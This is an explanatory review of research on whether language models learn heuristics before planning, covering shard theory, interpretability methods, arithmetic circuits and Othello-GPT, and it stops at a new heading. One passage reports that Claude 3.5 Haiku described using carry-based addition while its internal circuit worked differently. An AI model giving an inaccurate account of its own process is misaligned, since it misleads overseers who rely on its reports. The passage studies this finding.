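# Do Language Models Learn Heuristics Before They Learn to Plan?

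## What the heuristics-first claim says and how it can be tested

A heuristic is a simple rule for deciding what to do based on a pattern in the situation, without working through the problem. It is right often enough to be useful. Planning means representing a future outcome and choosing present steps because of it. Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists all study how learners acquire the two, and a common view is that heuristics come first and planning later grows out of them. Researchers can test this view unusually well in artificial neural networks, because they can save copies of a network as it learns, examine the inside of each copy and change its parts.

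A driver who turns left at the church because that turn has always brought her home is using a heuristic. When she uses a map to work out the route to an address she has never visited, she is planning. On an ordinary day, nobody watching the car could tell which method she was using. A closed bridge further along would reveal the method, because she would find another route if she were using the map but would still turn left and get stuck if she were following the rule.

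The order can run either way in the same example, since a newcomer to the town may read the map for a month and then make the turns without thinking. Animal researchers call an action goal-directed when it depends on the animal knowing what the action brings and currently wanting that outcome. They call it a habit when the situation triggers it whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. Their textbooks usually describe rats as moving from goal-directed action to habit, the reverse of what the heuristics-first picture would suggest.

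Reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from reward, makes the contrast between the two drivers exact. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, distinguish running a model of the world forward from looking up an answer stored earlier. The model has two parts: T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and R(s′), the reward to expect there. A planner scores an action by summing over the situations it might lead to:

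Q(s,a) = Σ T(s′|s,a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s′) is the worth of carrying on from s′, and γ is a number below one that discounts later rewards. An agent that relies on stored answers has no T. It keeps a single number for each action in each situation and corrects it a little after every experience:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η × [R(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. In a simple example without discounting, getting home is worth 1, η is 0.1, and the left turn at the church leads to a mill road and then over the bridge. The stored numbers for the left turn and the mill road are both 1 when the bridge closes. The first failed trip lowers the mill road's number to 0.9 and leaves the left turn's at 1. The second trip lowers the left turn's number to 0.99. A planner, by contrast, changes one entry in T and has a new route the same morning.

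Stored answers take little computation to use. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with how far ahead a planner looks, so simulating them all soon becomes impractical, and the programs that play Go and chess well use learned heuristics to choose which futures to simulate. Other methods fall between stored answers and full planning. Carvalho and colleagues devote most of their survey to one of them, the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each later place but keeps the value of those places separate. An agent that uses it adjusts quickly when a destination loses its value and slowly when a road closes, so one successful adjustment is weak evidence that an agent can plan in general.

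### The reasoning behind the claim

The heuristics-first view holds that learners acquire heuristics before planning and that they build planning out of those heuristics. The first claim could be true without the second. For example, a learner might pick up crude rules, learn to plan in a separate way, and gradually lose the rules.

The argument for construction starts from the fact that reward can strengthen only what the learner already does. A beginner with a poor model of the world and no sense of which futures to consider will plan badly, and bad plans rarely lead to reward. Something already competent has to guide the learner to rewards first. Reward can then reinforce those successes and the steps that led to them.

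The best-known form of this argument in AI is shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in a September 2022 post about human values on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), whose summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes a shard as an influence on decisions that past reinforcement has formed and that certain contexts activate. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led up to it, such as the decision to visit the friend or to tell a joke.

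Turner and Pope illustrate their account of planning with a baby and a pouch of juice. At first the baby has little more than a reflex to grab and drink juice that is in front of it. The taste of sugar activates reward circuitry in the brain, which strengthens the reflex. Meanwhile the brain is learning, from prediction alone, what tends to follow what, and the baby begins to register that there is juice behind it, out of sight. One day it happens to turn round, and the old reflex fires. The reward now also strengthens turning round when the baby's model of the room has juice behind it. After many such episodes, reward strengthens a new kind of rule, which is to make a movement if the brain predicts that it will bring juice into view. Turner and Pope consider this a crude beginning of planning. Later the shards bid for and against whole plans, and a planner has to resolve the bids into one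 course of action.

Without the grabbing reflex, the baby would have received no reward for turning round. But it learned its model of the room through prediction, not from its heuristics. Shard theory claims only that using such a model to choose actions develops from heuristics, which is a narrower claim than the slogan "heuristics first" suggests.

Beren (2022) puts shard theory in machine-learning terms and interprets shards as cached behaviours, which we should expect from training methods that store what worked instead of solving the problem afresh each time. On this interpretation, an early shard is a habit, like a driver's habit of turning left at the church. According to the topic page *Shard Theory*, later shards in a large network can be sophisticated enough for an observer to model them as players in a negotiation. Readers complained that the theory starts with if-then rules and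 ends with small agents bargaining, without explaining how the rules become agents. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap.

In *Social agency*, an essay drafted in January 2023 and published with additions in 2026, Schmied objects to the direction of the whole account, arguing that people copy long-term planning from others rather than developing it from reflexes and motor skills. If someone orders food for next week, the reward arrives seven days later, and it is hard to see how a brain could trace the reward back to the order and strengthen that behavior. More plausibly, people pick up ordering ahead, like most of what passes for foresight, because others around them do it and approve of it. One reader replied that a person locked in a room with a deck of cards and the rules of solitaire would surely get better at solitaire. That seems right, and it limits the objection to plans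 whose results come slowly, where it is strongest anyway.

Schmied presents the essay as a braindump, and its evidence is mostly introspection. But it raises an important possibility for language models. Because they learn from text written by people who plan, they could learn to plan by imitation, without having to build planning from their own rules.

### How a language model works and learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions in the text, so the list for "it" can include information about the noun it refers to. Then a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. The MLP is made of units called neurons. When the incoming numbers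 fit a neuron's pattern, the neuron adds its own amounts to the numbers in the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

A model's activations are the numbers that pass through its layers. A neuron that responds to a pattern and shifts the output towards certain answers is already rather like a heuristic, and a network could in principle rely on a bag of heuristics, many such rules whose effects add up to produce the answer. Planning requires some part of the activations to represent a later outcome and affect the present choice. A model can also plan in the text it writes. Each new token becomes input for the next run, so the model can write out intermediate steps, check them and change its approach, as a person does on scratch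 paper. This is deliberate reasoning, and anyone can read it. Latent planning is planning that happens in the activations and never appears in the text.

The connections between these units have strengths, called weights, which start out random. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model reads a large amount of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody instructs the model to plan, but planning could still help because the right word now sometimes depends on a word further on. One hypothesis is that planning is a resource-intensive way to reduce prediction error.

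Pretraining produces a base model. Developers usually train it further on examples of helpful replies, and then often by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, a checking program or a second model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This kind of RL has nothing to reinforce if the model never produces a good answer, which is the limitation the juice story relies on. But the baby predicts and earns rewards over the same months, while a language model does most of its learning by prediction before it receives any reward.

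### Four things "first" can mean

There are several kinds of evidence for the heuristics-first claim. People describe them all with the word "first", but only one is direct evidence about the order of learning.

In the plainest sense, "before" means earlier in the training of one model. Researchers can test this by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different moments in its training, and testing each one. If the early copies follow a crude rule and the later copies plan, then that model learned the rule before it learned to plan. However, a mechanism can form before test scores change, so a skill may develop earlier than the scores indicate. The order of learning also doesn't show whether the later mechanism reuses parts of the earlier one. Researchers can test for reuse by, for instance, disabling those parts in the finished model and seeing whether it can still plan.

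"First" can also mean present in smaller models of a family. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) compare five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on small tasks that call for planning. If only the largest plans, the natural conclusion is that planning takes capacity. But all five models had finished training, and a small model is not an earlier stage of a large one, so the comparison doesn't show when in its training the largest model began to plan.

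Sometimes "first" refers to an earlier training stage. A base model might give quick, patterned answers, while the same model after RL gives long, self-checking ones. But engineers chose to put pretraining before RL, so the order of the stages isn't a finding about how models learn. Researchers also can't be sure what RL added until they look for planning in the base model, which may already have been able to plan but rarely did.

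Last, "first" can mean earlier within a single computation, as when the lower layers of a network recognise patterns and the upper layers combine them. The order of these steps doesn't by itself show the order in which the network learned them. A cook who lights the oven before mixing the dough may have learned to mix dough years before she learned to use an oven.

### Looking inside a network

Right answers alone cannot show that a model plans, because a long enough list of rules will match a planner on any fixed set of problems. Researchers can change the problems or look at how the network arrives at its answers.

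The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of a model's activations. If a probe can predict from the activations which word will come five tokens later, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its future tokens very well, but that wouldn't show that the model plans. Several earlier studies counted this kind of successful decoding as evidence of planning, a standard that Hanna and Ameisen reject as too loose.

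A finer-grained method is to look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that each represent one recognisable property. Single neurons are poor candidates because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Hanna and Ameisen instead use transcoders, auxiliary networks trained to imitate the model's MLPs. A transcoder encodes an MLP's input as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, and approximates the MLP's output from that list. Each position in the list is a feature. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it makes more likely, so the label is a human judgement.

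Researchers can use the features to map a circuit, which is the subset of the model's parts that carries out a given task, along with the connections among them. The strength of a connection is the amount by which one feature directly raises another's activation. In the method Hanna and Ameisen use, these strengths are exact as long as the attention patterns are held fixed at their values for the input being studied. The method therefore doesn't explain how the model came to attend where it did.

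To find out what causes an output, researchers change the model's activations and see what happens. They set a feature to zero (ablation), copy activations from one run into another (patching), or add something to the activations to push the model in some direction (steering). If the model stops writing a word once its supposed plan for that word is removed, that is much stronger evidence of a plan than any probe can provide. Interventions can also mislead, because removing almost anything may do damage. Hanna and Ameisen found that zeroing random features sometimes hurt performance, though boosting random features never improved it. A part may also look unused because another part takes over when it is removed. Intervening on a finished model shows how it works now, but researchers have to repeat the experiments on training checkpoints to learn when the mechanism arose.

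Probes find plans too easily, while circuit searches find simple rules more easily than complex structures spread over many layers. A researcher who finds a bag of heuristics may therefore have found only the part of the mechanism that was easiest to see.

### When a hidden representation counts as a plan

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two causal conditions. Suppose a model has read n tokens and its activations contain a representation of some later word or concept t. Forward planning requires that this representation cause the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so t comes after the next token. Backward planning requires that the same representation also cause the model to write a context that leads up to t and makes it fit.

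Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin by the time it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. This would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the Austin representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" follows naturally whether or not the model knows the capital.

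The backward condition is closer than the forward one to what the driver does with her map, because her destination decides her turns. A model that meets only the forward condition represents a destination in its activations, but that representation doesn't change the words it writes on the way there. For a sentence that is to end in "umbrella", the model meets the backward condition if its representation of "umbrella" causes it to write "an" beforehand, even though "a" is the more common word.

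## How pretrained models do arithmetic

One-step arithmetic can show whether a language model has a general method for subtraction or relies on rules of thumb, but not whether it plans. When a model completes "226 − 68 =" with 158, the whole answer is one token, so there are no words in between for a plan to shape. Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires an outcome at least two tokens away. The evidence on whether models use a general method is unusually detailed, down to single neurons and, for one model, through most of its training.

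*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that models rely on rules of thumb. It studies four base models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.) Each prompt contains two whole numbers from 0 to 300, one of the four basic operations and an equals sign. Each number is a single token, so the model receives 226 as one symbol, with no separate digits to line up in columns. Llama3-8B still gets 97% of the additions and 96% of the subtractions right.

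### Finding the parts that do the work

Nikankin and colleagues located the relevant parts of the network by patching. They ran Llama3-8B on a problem such as "21 + 17 =" and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one part with the recorded output. If the answer depends on that part, 158 becomes less probable and 38 more probable. They measured the effect as

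E = ½ × [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the same probability after it. They did this at every position in the prompt, for every MLP and every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention), and averaged the results over many problems.

Very few attention heads had much effect. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, another copies the second number, and a third copies the operation. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer at that position. A probe can read the answer there with high accuracy only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

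To check that these parts were enough, the researchers replaced the output of every other part with its average over all the arithmetic prompts. This removes whatever the part contributes about the particular problem. They then divided the right answer's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, by the highest score of any token. With NL as the name for this ratio, a circuit's faithfulness is

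F = (NL(circuit) − NL(nothing)) / (NL(whole model) − NL(nothing))

where "nothing" stands for a network with averages in place of every part. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. It therefore recovers 96% of the difference between a network with no information about the problem and the intact one. This is a result about scores, so it doesn't mean that the circuit answers 96% of problems correctly.

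That circuit still contained whole MLPs, each with many thousands of neurons. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average barely changes the output if the neuron fires about equally on every problem, and when the researchers patched neurons one at a time, few had much effect. The model still did the arithmetic when they kept only the 200 most influential neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, and replaced the rest with their averages. These neurons differ by operation, and the 3,200 selected for subtraction across 16 layers only partly overlap with those selected for addition.

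### How coarse rules add up to an exact answer

One subtraction neuron, in layer 24, fires when the result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. In the running example, this raises the score of 158, but also that of 171. Other neurons respond to a remainder, such as when the first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, or to a digit pattern, such as a 6 in the tens place of the result. One fires when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal and raises the score of 0. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and these often supply information to later layers instead of directly favouring an answer.

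A made-up example shows how such neurons can together single out one number. Suppose one neuron adds 2 to the score of every number from 150 to 180, a second does the same for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers with 5 in the tens place. Among the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 gets all three additions, but twenty others get two. The model converts scores to probabilities with the exponential function, so 158 is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each of those twenty. Its probability is still only about 11%, because there are so many other numbers. With three neurons of each kind, it rises to 95%. No neuron in this example computes the answer, and each makes only a small difference.

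Nikankin and colleagues used a program to sort the neurons into types. For each candidate heuristic, the program compared the problems the heuristic covers with the problems that most strongly activated the neuron. If the two lists overlapped by more than 60%, it assigned the heuristic to the neuron. By this standard, 91% of the top neurons implemented at least one heuristic. The researchers wrote the list of heuristics themselves after looking at activation patterns, and they acknowledge that people may recognise only the patterns that make sense to them.

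Labels alone don't show that the heuristics cause the answers, so the researchers ran two knockout tests. In the first, they silenced all the neurons that follow one type of rule, such as responding when the first number is even. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved about two thirds of the problems that fit the rule because each answer draws on several types of heuristic. Some neurons also fail to fire on problems that their rule covers, so the model was not relying on them there.

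In the second test, the researchers used each problem's numbers and result to work out which rules should apply, then silenced neurons that implement those rules. This did far more damage than silencing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit the problem. The researchers could therefore tell which neurons a right answer depended on without first watching the model solve that problem, which is strong evidence that the labels describe what the neurons do.

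Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, which is puzzling because a model that relies on a patchy collection of rules should fail where few rules apply. The neurons did give the correct number slightly less total support on those problems, which looks more like imprecision in the neurons than a gap in the collection.

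### Pythia's arithmetic during training

Pythia-6.9B has public checkpoints, so Nikankin and colleagues could look for the heuristics earlier in its training. They examined a checkpoint every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the last at step 143,000. The neurons that implement heuristics in the finished model came to do so gradually, with a larger share in place at each successive checkpoint.

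Earlier checkpoints also had heuristic neurons that no longer served as such in the finished model. To see how much these mattered, the researchers measured faithfulness twice at each checkpoint, once with all its heuristic neurons and once with only those shared with the finished model. On average, the shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution. This average includes late checkpoints, which presumably resemble the finished model most, so the share at step 23,000 may well be lower.

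The researchers then repeated the problem-by-problem knockout at each checkpoint. Silencing 25 matching neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero, while silencing randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. They found no sign that the heuristics had displaced an earlier mechanism.

This is evidence about "first" in the literal sense, the order of learning within one model. It supports only part of the heuristics-first picture, because Pythia learned heuristics early but no general algorithm later replaced them or grew out of them. A small transformer that learns to trace chains of variables, however, does acquire a general procedure after its heuristics.

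Nikankin and colleagues' analysis also leaves out the first 16% of Pythia's training. A different mechanism might have produced the model's earliest right answers and disappeared before step 23,000. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) follows a model through its checkpoints and describes an early stage in which the model mostly learns the regularities of language. The paper treats these regularities as the foundation for arithmetic. The Pythia analysis begins too late to show any such stage.

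A larger limitation is that Pythia is bad at arithmetic. At the end of training it gets 30% of the additions right, 27% of the multiplications and only 4% of the subtractions. It gets 75% of the divisions right, largely because half of them have the answer 0. The researchers studied the problems it answered correctly, so their account of how the heuristics developed comes from a model that never became competent at the task. Llama3-8B uses similar heuristics and is right nearly every time, but nobody can infer from Pythia how Llama became so much better.

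### Evidence for a more orderly method

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition with different tools and described something closer to a procedure. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they mapped the circuit that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, uses for 36 + 59. They found two pathways that run in parallel. One estimates the sum, with features that respond to a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and then to a sum near 92. The other computes the exact last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The two pathways combine to give 95.

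When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the circuit computes the answer differently. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to add by a separate process. This matters for the possibility, raised in Schmied's essay, that language models learn to plan by imitation, because here the model learned to describe a human method without learning to use it.

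The last-digit feature is also active outside written sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. They also found it active in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose founding date implied that the volume appeared in 1995. When they replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the model's predicted year changed to 1998. A rule that only matched the look of a written sum would not transfer to these cases. Still, the researchers themselves call the pathways heuristics, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

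Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, make the strongest claim for an algorithm, and two of their three models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, are also in Nikankin and colleagues' study. The third is Llama-3.1-8B. They propose that the models represent a number a by its size together with its position on several dials:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

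Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial with T marks. On the ten-mark dial, 6, 36 and 226 share a position because they end in the same digit. The two-mark dial separates odd numbers from even ones. A single dial combined with the straight line for size would trace a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure, with all its dials, a helix.

In what they call the Clock method, the model adds two numbers by rotating the dials. To add 36 and 59 on the ten-mark dial, it starts at 6, moves on 9 marks and lands on 5. The hundred-mark dial lands on 95. Mathematically, a rotation needs only the two positions and an identity such as

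cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

where x and y are the angles for the two numbers. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's activations with the correct ones. This raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34. A nine-term helix approximation of the correct activations raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial approximation raised it by 3.09. So the model does use something very like the helix. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines two helices into a third, which would make the method a Clock. They acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods, and they found weaker evidence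 for it in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

Their patching matters because periodic patterns alone prove little. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods of 2, 5 and 10 in almost every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network, on the same text as a transformer, the attention-and-MLP design most current language models use. The LSTM's number representations had the stronger period-10 pattern, but a probe could read the last digit from them no better than chance.

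### A small adding machine inside Llama

The most detailed account so far comes from questions about the calendar. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B which month is six months after August. They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months in a circle and could, in principle, answer by moving around that circle.

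Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations between tasks. When they copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Llama often fails on long intervals, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of the interventions on questions it had got wrong, the patched activations still produced the right sum (30 in this example), so in those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

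Much of the adding happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Silencing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. The model uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition.

The 28 neurons fall into groups by period: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron responds to a fairly simple pattern. For example, one neuron in the period-5 group multiplies two inputs. For questions about the time of day, one input responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5. This neuron alone covers a small part of the problem, but each neuron in the group pushes the activations in some direction on the five-mark dial, and the combined push is towards the correct remainder.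 Silencing just the two neurons in the period-2 group moved probability from the right answer to neighbouring ones, because the model could no longer separate odd from even as sharply.

### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Feucht and colleagues' neurons would probably count as heuristics in Nikankin and colleagues' study. For example, a neuron that fires when a number leaves remainder 2 on division by 5 implements a heuristic for remainders. Calling it a heuristic describes what activates it. The remainder can also be treated as a position on a dial with five marks, which describes how the neuron's contribution fits with those of its neighbours.

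Column addition has the same two levels. It relies on memorised facts such as 6 + 9 = 15, but it is more than a bag of facts because a procedure fixes which ones to use and how to combine them. The grouping by period provides some of this organisation in Llama's addition. It also helps explain the model's mistakes. If a sound method runs on slightly noisy parts, errors should come from weak support for the right answer rather than a shortage of relevant rules, and Nikankin and colleagues found this pattern.

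The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism, since many kinds of heuristic rely on them. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that models may use other mechanisms alongside the Clock. For addition, "heuristics" and "algorithm" seem to describe largely the same mechanism, the first neuron by neuron and the second as a whole. The case for an algorithm is weaker for integer division and multiplication by 1.5, where the helix captured less of the effect than a general-purpose statistical summary of the activations did.

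Reuse of the same neurons across formats often suggests a general procedure, but it isn't conclusive either. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. However, the model had already computed the answer in the successful run, so the copied activations may simply have contained it. Also, only 30.6% of the shared neurons kept exactly the same type of heuristic in all three formats.

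A different task shows what a model does when heuristics really are the better description. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The exact answer depends on the sign of

M = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of their units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute about +1.96 and the units −2, so M is −0.04 and 1.2 m is larger by a little. The models were accurate when M was far from zero and much worse when it was close.

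Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a small Qwen3 model would prefer one answer to the other. For the close comparisons, the exact value of M explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences, while two crude facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76%. The model seems to weigh these cues against each other without accounting enough for the size of each difference, and it often gets the answer wrong when they disagree. The researchers' interventions support their account of what the model compares more than their claim that it does so crudely. Changing the activations that represent the two differences affected the answers more reliably than changing those that represent each length on a common scale. But the researchers predicted the new answers by adding the exact differences, which is a correct way to compare lengths.

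So these models can use an orderly method for one task and crude cues for a closely related one. Other researchers have reported a bag of heuristics in a network that predicts legal moves in Othello, where loose rules could cover every case.

This makes Pythia's training history harder to interpret. Nikankin and colleagues tested at each checkpoint whether neurons with recognisable number patterns were producing the answers. Both a loose collection of rules and a well-organised set like Llama's would pass that test, so the rules could have become better coordinated between step 23,000 and step 143,000 without changing the test result. In their own pretraining runs, Fu and colleagues found that periodic number features and the ability to read digits from them grew together smoothly. That fits a gradual change in coordination, though they studied how a much smaller model represents numbers,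 not how it adds them. Sorting the neurons by period at each Pythia checkpoint, as Feucht and colleagues did for the finished Llama, would show whether an algorithm gradually formed among the heuristics.

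## Board and street-map models: loose rules or an internal map?

In a board game or a drive across a city, the right next move depends on the current position, which changes with every move. A network that learns only from lists of moves never sees that position directly. It could rely on loose rules about recent moves, or it could work out the current position from the moves so far. If it works out the position, it has a world model, an internal representation of its environment's structure that it uses to produce its output. A world model is not a plan, but a planner needs one to predict where a move would lead.

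### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received each move as a token naming a square, and was not given the board, the colours or the rules. Its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so it had no strategy to copy and no reason to plan for an outcome.

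On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the games that open on square C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Simple probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. The simple probes failed because the network represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. As Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, simple probes are more than 99% accurate when trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white.

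To test whether the network uses this internal board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, then let the network continue. Measured against the changed board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, with errors falling from 2.59 to 0.06. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that calls out legal moves and keeps a grid of seeds matching the board. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it must have been using the seeds.

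The result holds across seven kinds of language model. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained them all on the same random games, and each made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to 3–6% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard treat this two-move task as a test of longer-term planning, but it scores only whether the moves are legal. A model can pass it by updating the board after the first move, without choosing that move for what it makes possible.

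### Many narrow rules produce one board

A person following a game keeps one board and updates it after each move, but a transformer has to work out much of the board again at every move, in only a few layers. This is because each layer can read only what the layers below it produced at earlier moves. The finished board for move 20 is in a fairly high layer, so the lower layers can't start from it at move 21.

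Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 found that it tracks the board with many narrow rules. One neuron, which Singh and colleagues also describe, fires when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's internal board towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is correct if the new disc and one on D4 have trapped the two discs between them. If D4 is empty, nothing on that line changes colour and the rule is wrong. Later layers usually correct such mistakes, and the board that a probe reads from the lower layers often changes back and forth before it settles. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, so it isn't a general rule about trapping discs.

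Other neurons use the board to find legal moves. A move is legal when the discs along a line match one of 1,036 patterns. For three quarters of these patterns, the researchers found a neuron in the middle layers that detects the pattern almost perfectly. They concluded that the network probably uses a bag of heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside it.

Finding such rules by hand is slow, so Singh and colleagues automated the search with decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions. For each neuron, a program looked for up to four questions about the board and the last move whose answers would predict how strongly the neuron fired. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in firing for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons throughout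 whole layers with their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

Singh and colleagues tested more specifically how much the network depends on any one group of rules by silencing the neurons for a single pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. Outside the centre of the board, this reduced the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. So the rules do roughly what their descriptions say, but something else in the network usually supports the move too. Singh and colleagues note that some of the remaining computation, including circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, doesn't consist of such rules.

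Othello-GPT therefore has both heuristics and a world model, and the heuristics help produce the world model. Each rule covers a few squares and is sometimes wrong, but together the rules produce a nearly perfect representation of the board, which other parts of the network use. Addition in Llama has a similar structure, in which neurons with simple triggers jointly pick out a remainder. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* describes another mixture in a transformer that solves Sudoku. The transformer represents the puzzle by rows, columns and boxes, and a few dedicated neurons near the output detect when a simple solving rule applies.

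The internal board also seems to be more than a by-product of one set of rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear. They used directions found by a probe for one game to edit the network's internal board in the other. This worked nearly as well as using the other game's own probe, so the networks represent both boards in largely the same way, even though different rules update them.

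Whether this counts as a "world model" depends on the definition. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) require a representation of the current state that a simple function can read out, and they add tests for whether the network learned that representation and uses it. They deliberately don't require the network to simulate what an action would do. Othello-GPT has a world model by this standard, but it may still lack the ability to simulate different actions and compare their results, which the planner in the driving example needs.

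The network also follows the rules less reliably as a game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves reaches 7.1% by move 58. This is compatible with the 0.01% error rate because that rate counts only the top prediction and is averaged over whole games.

### A map of Manhattan that looked incoherent

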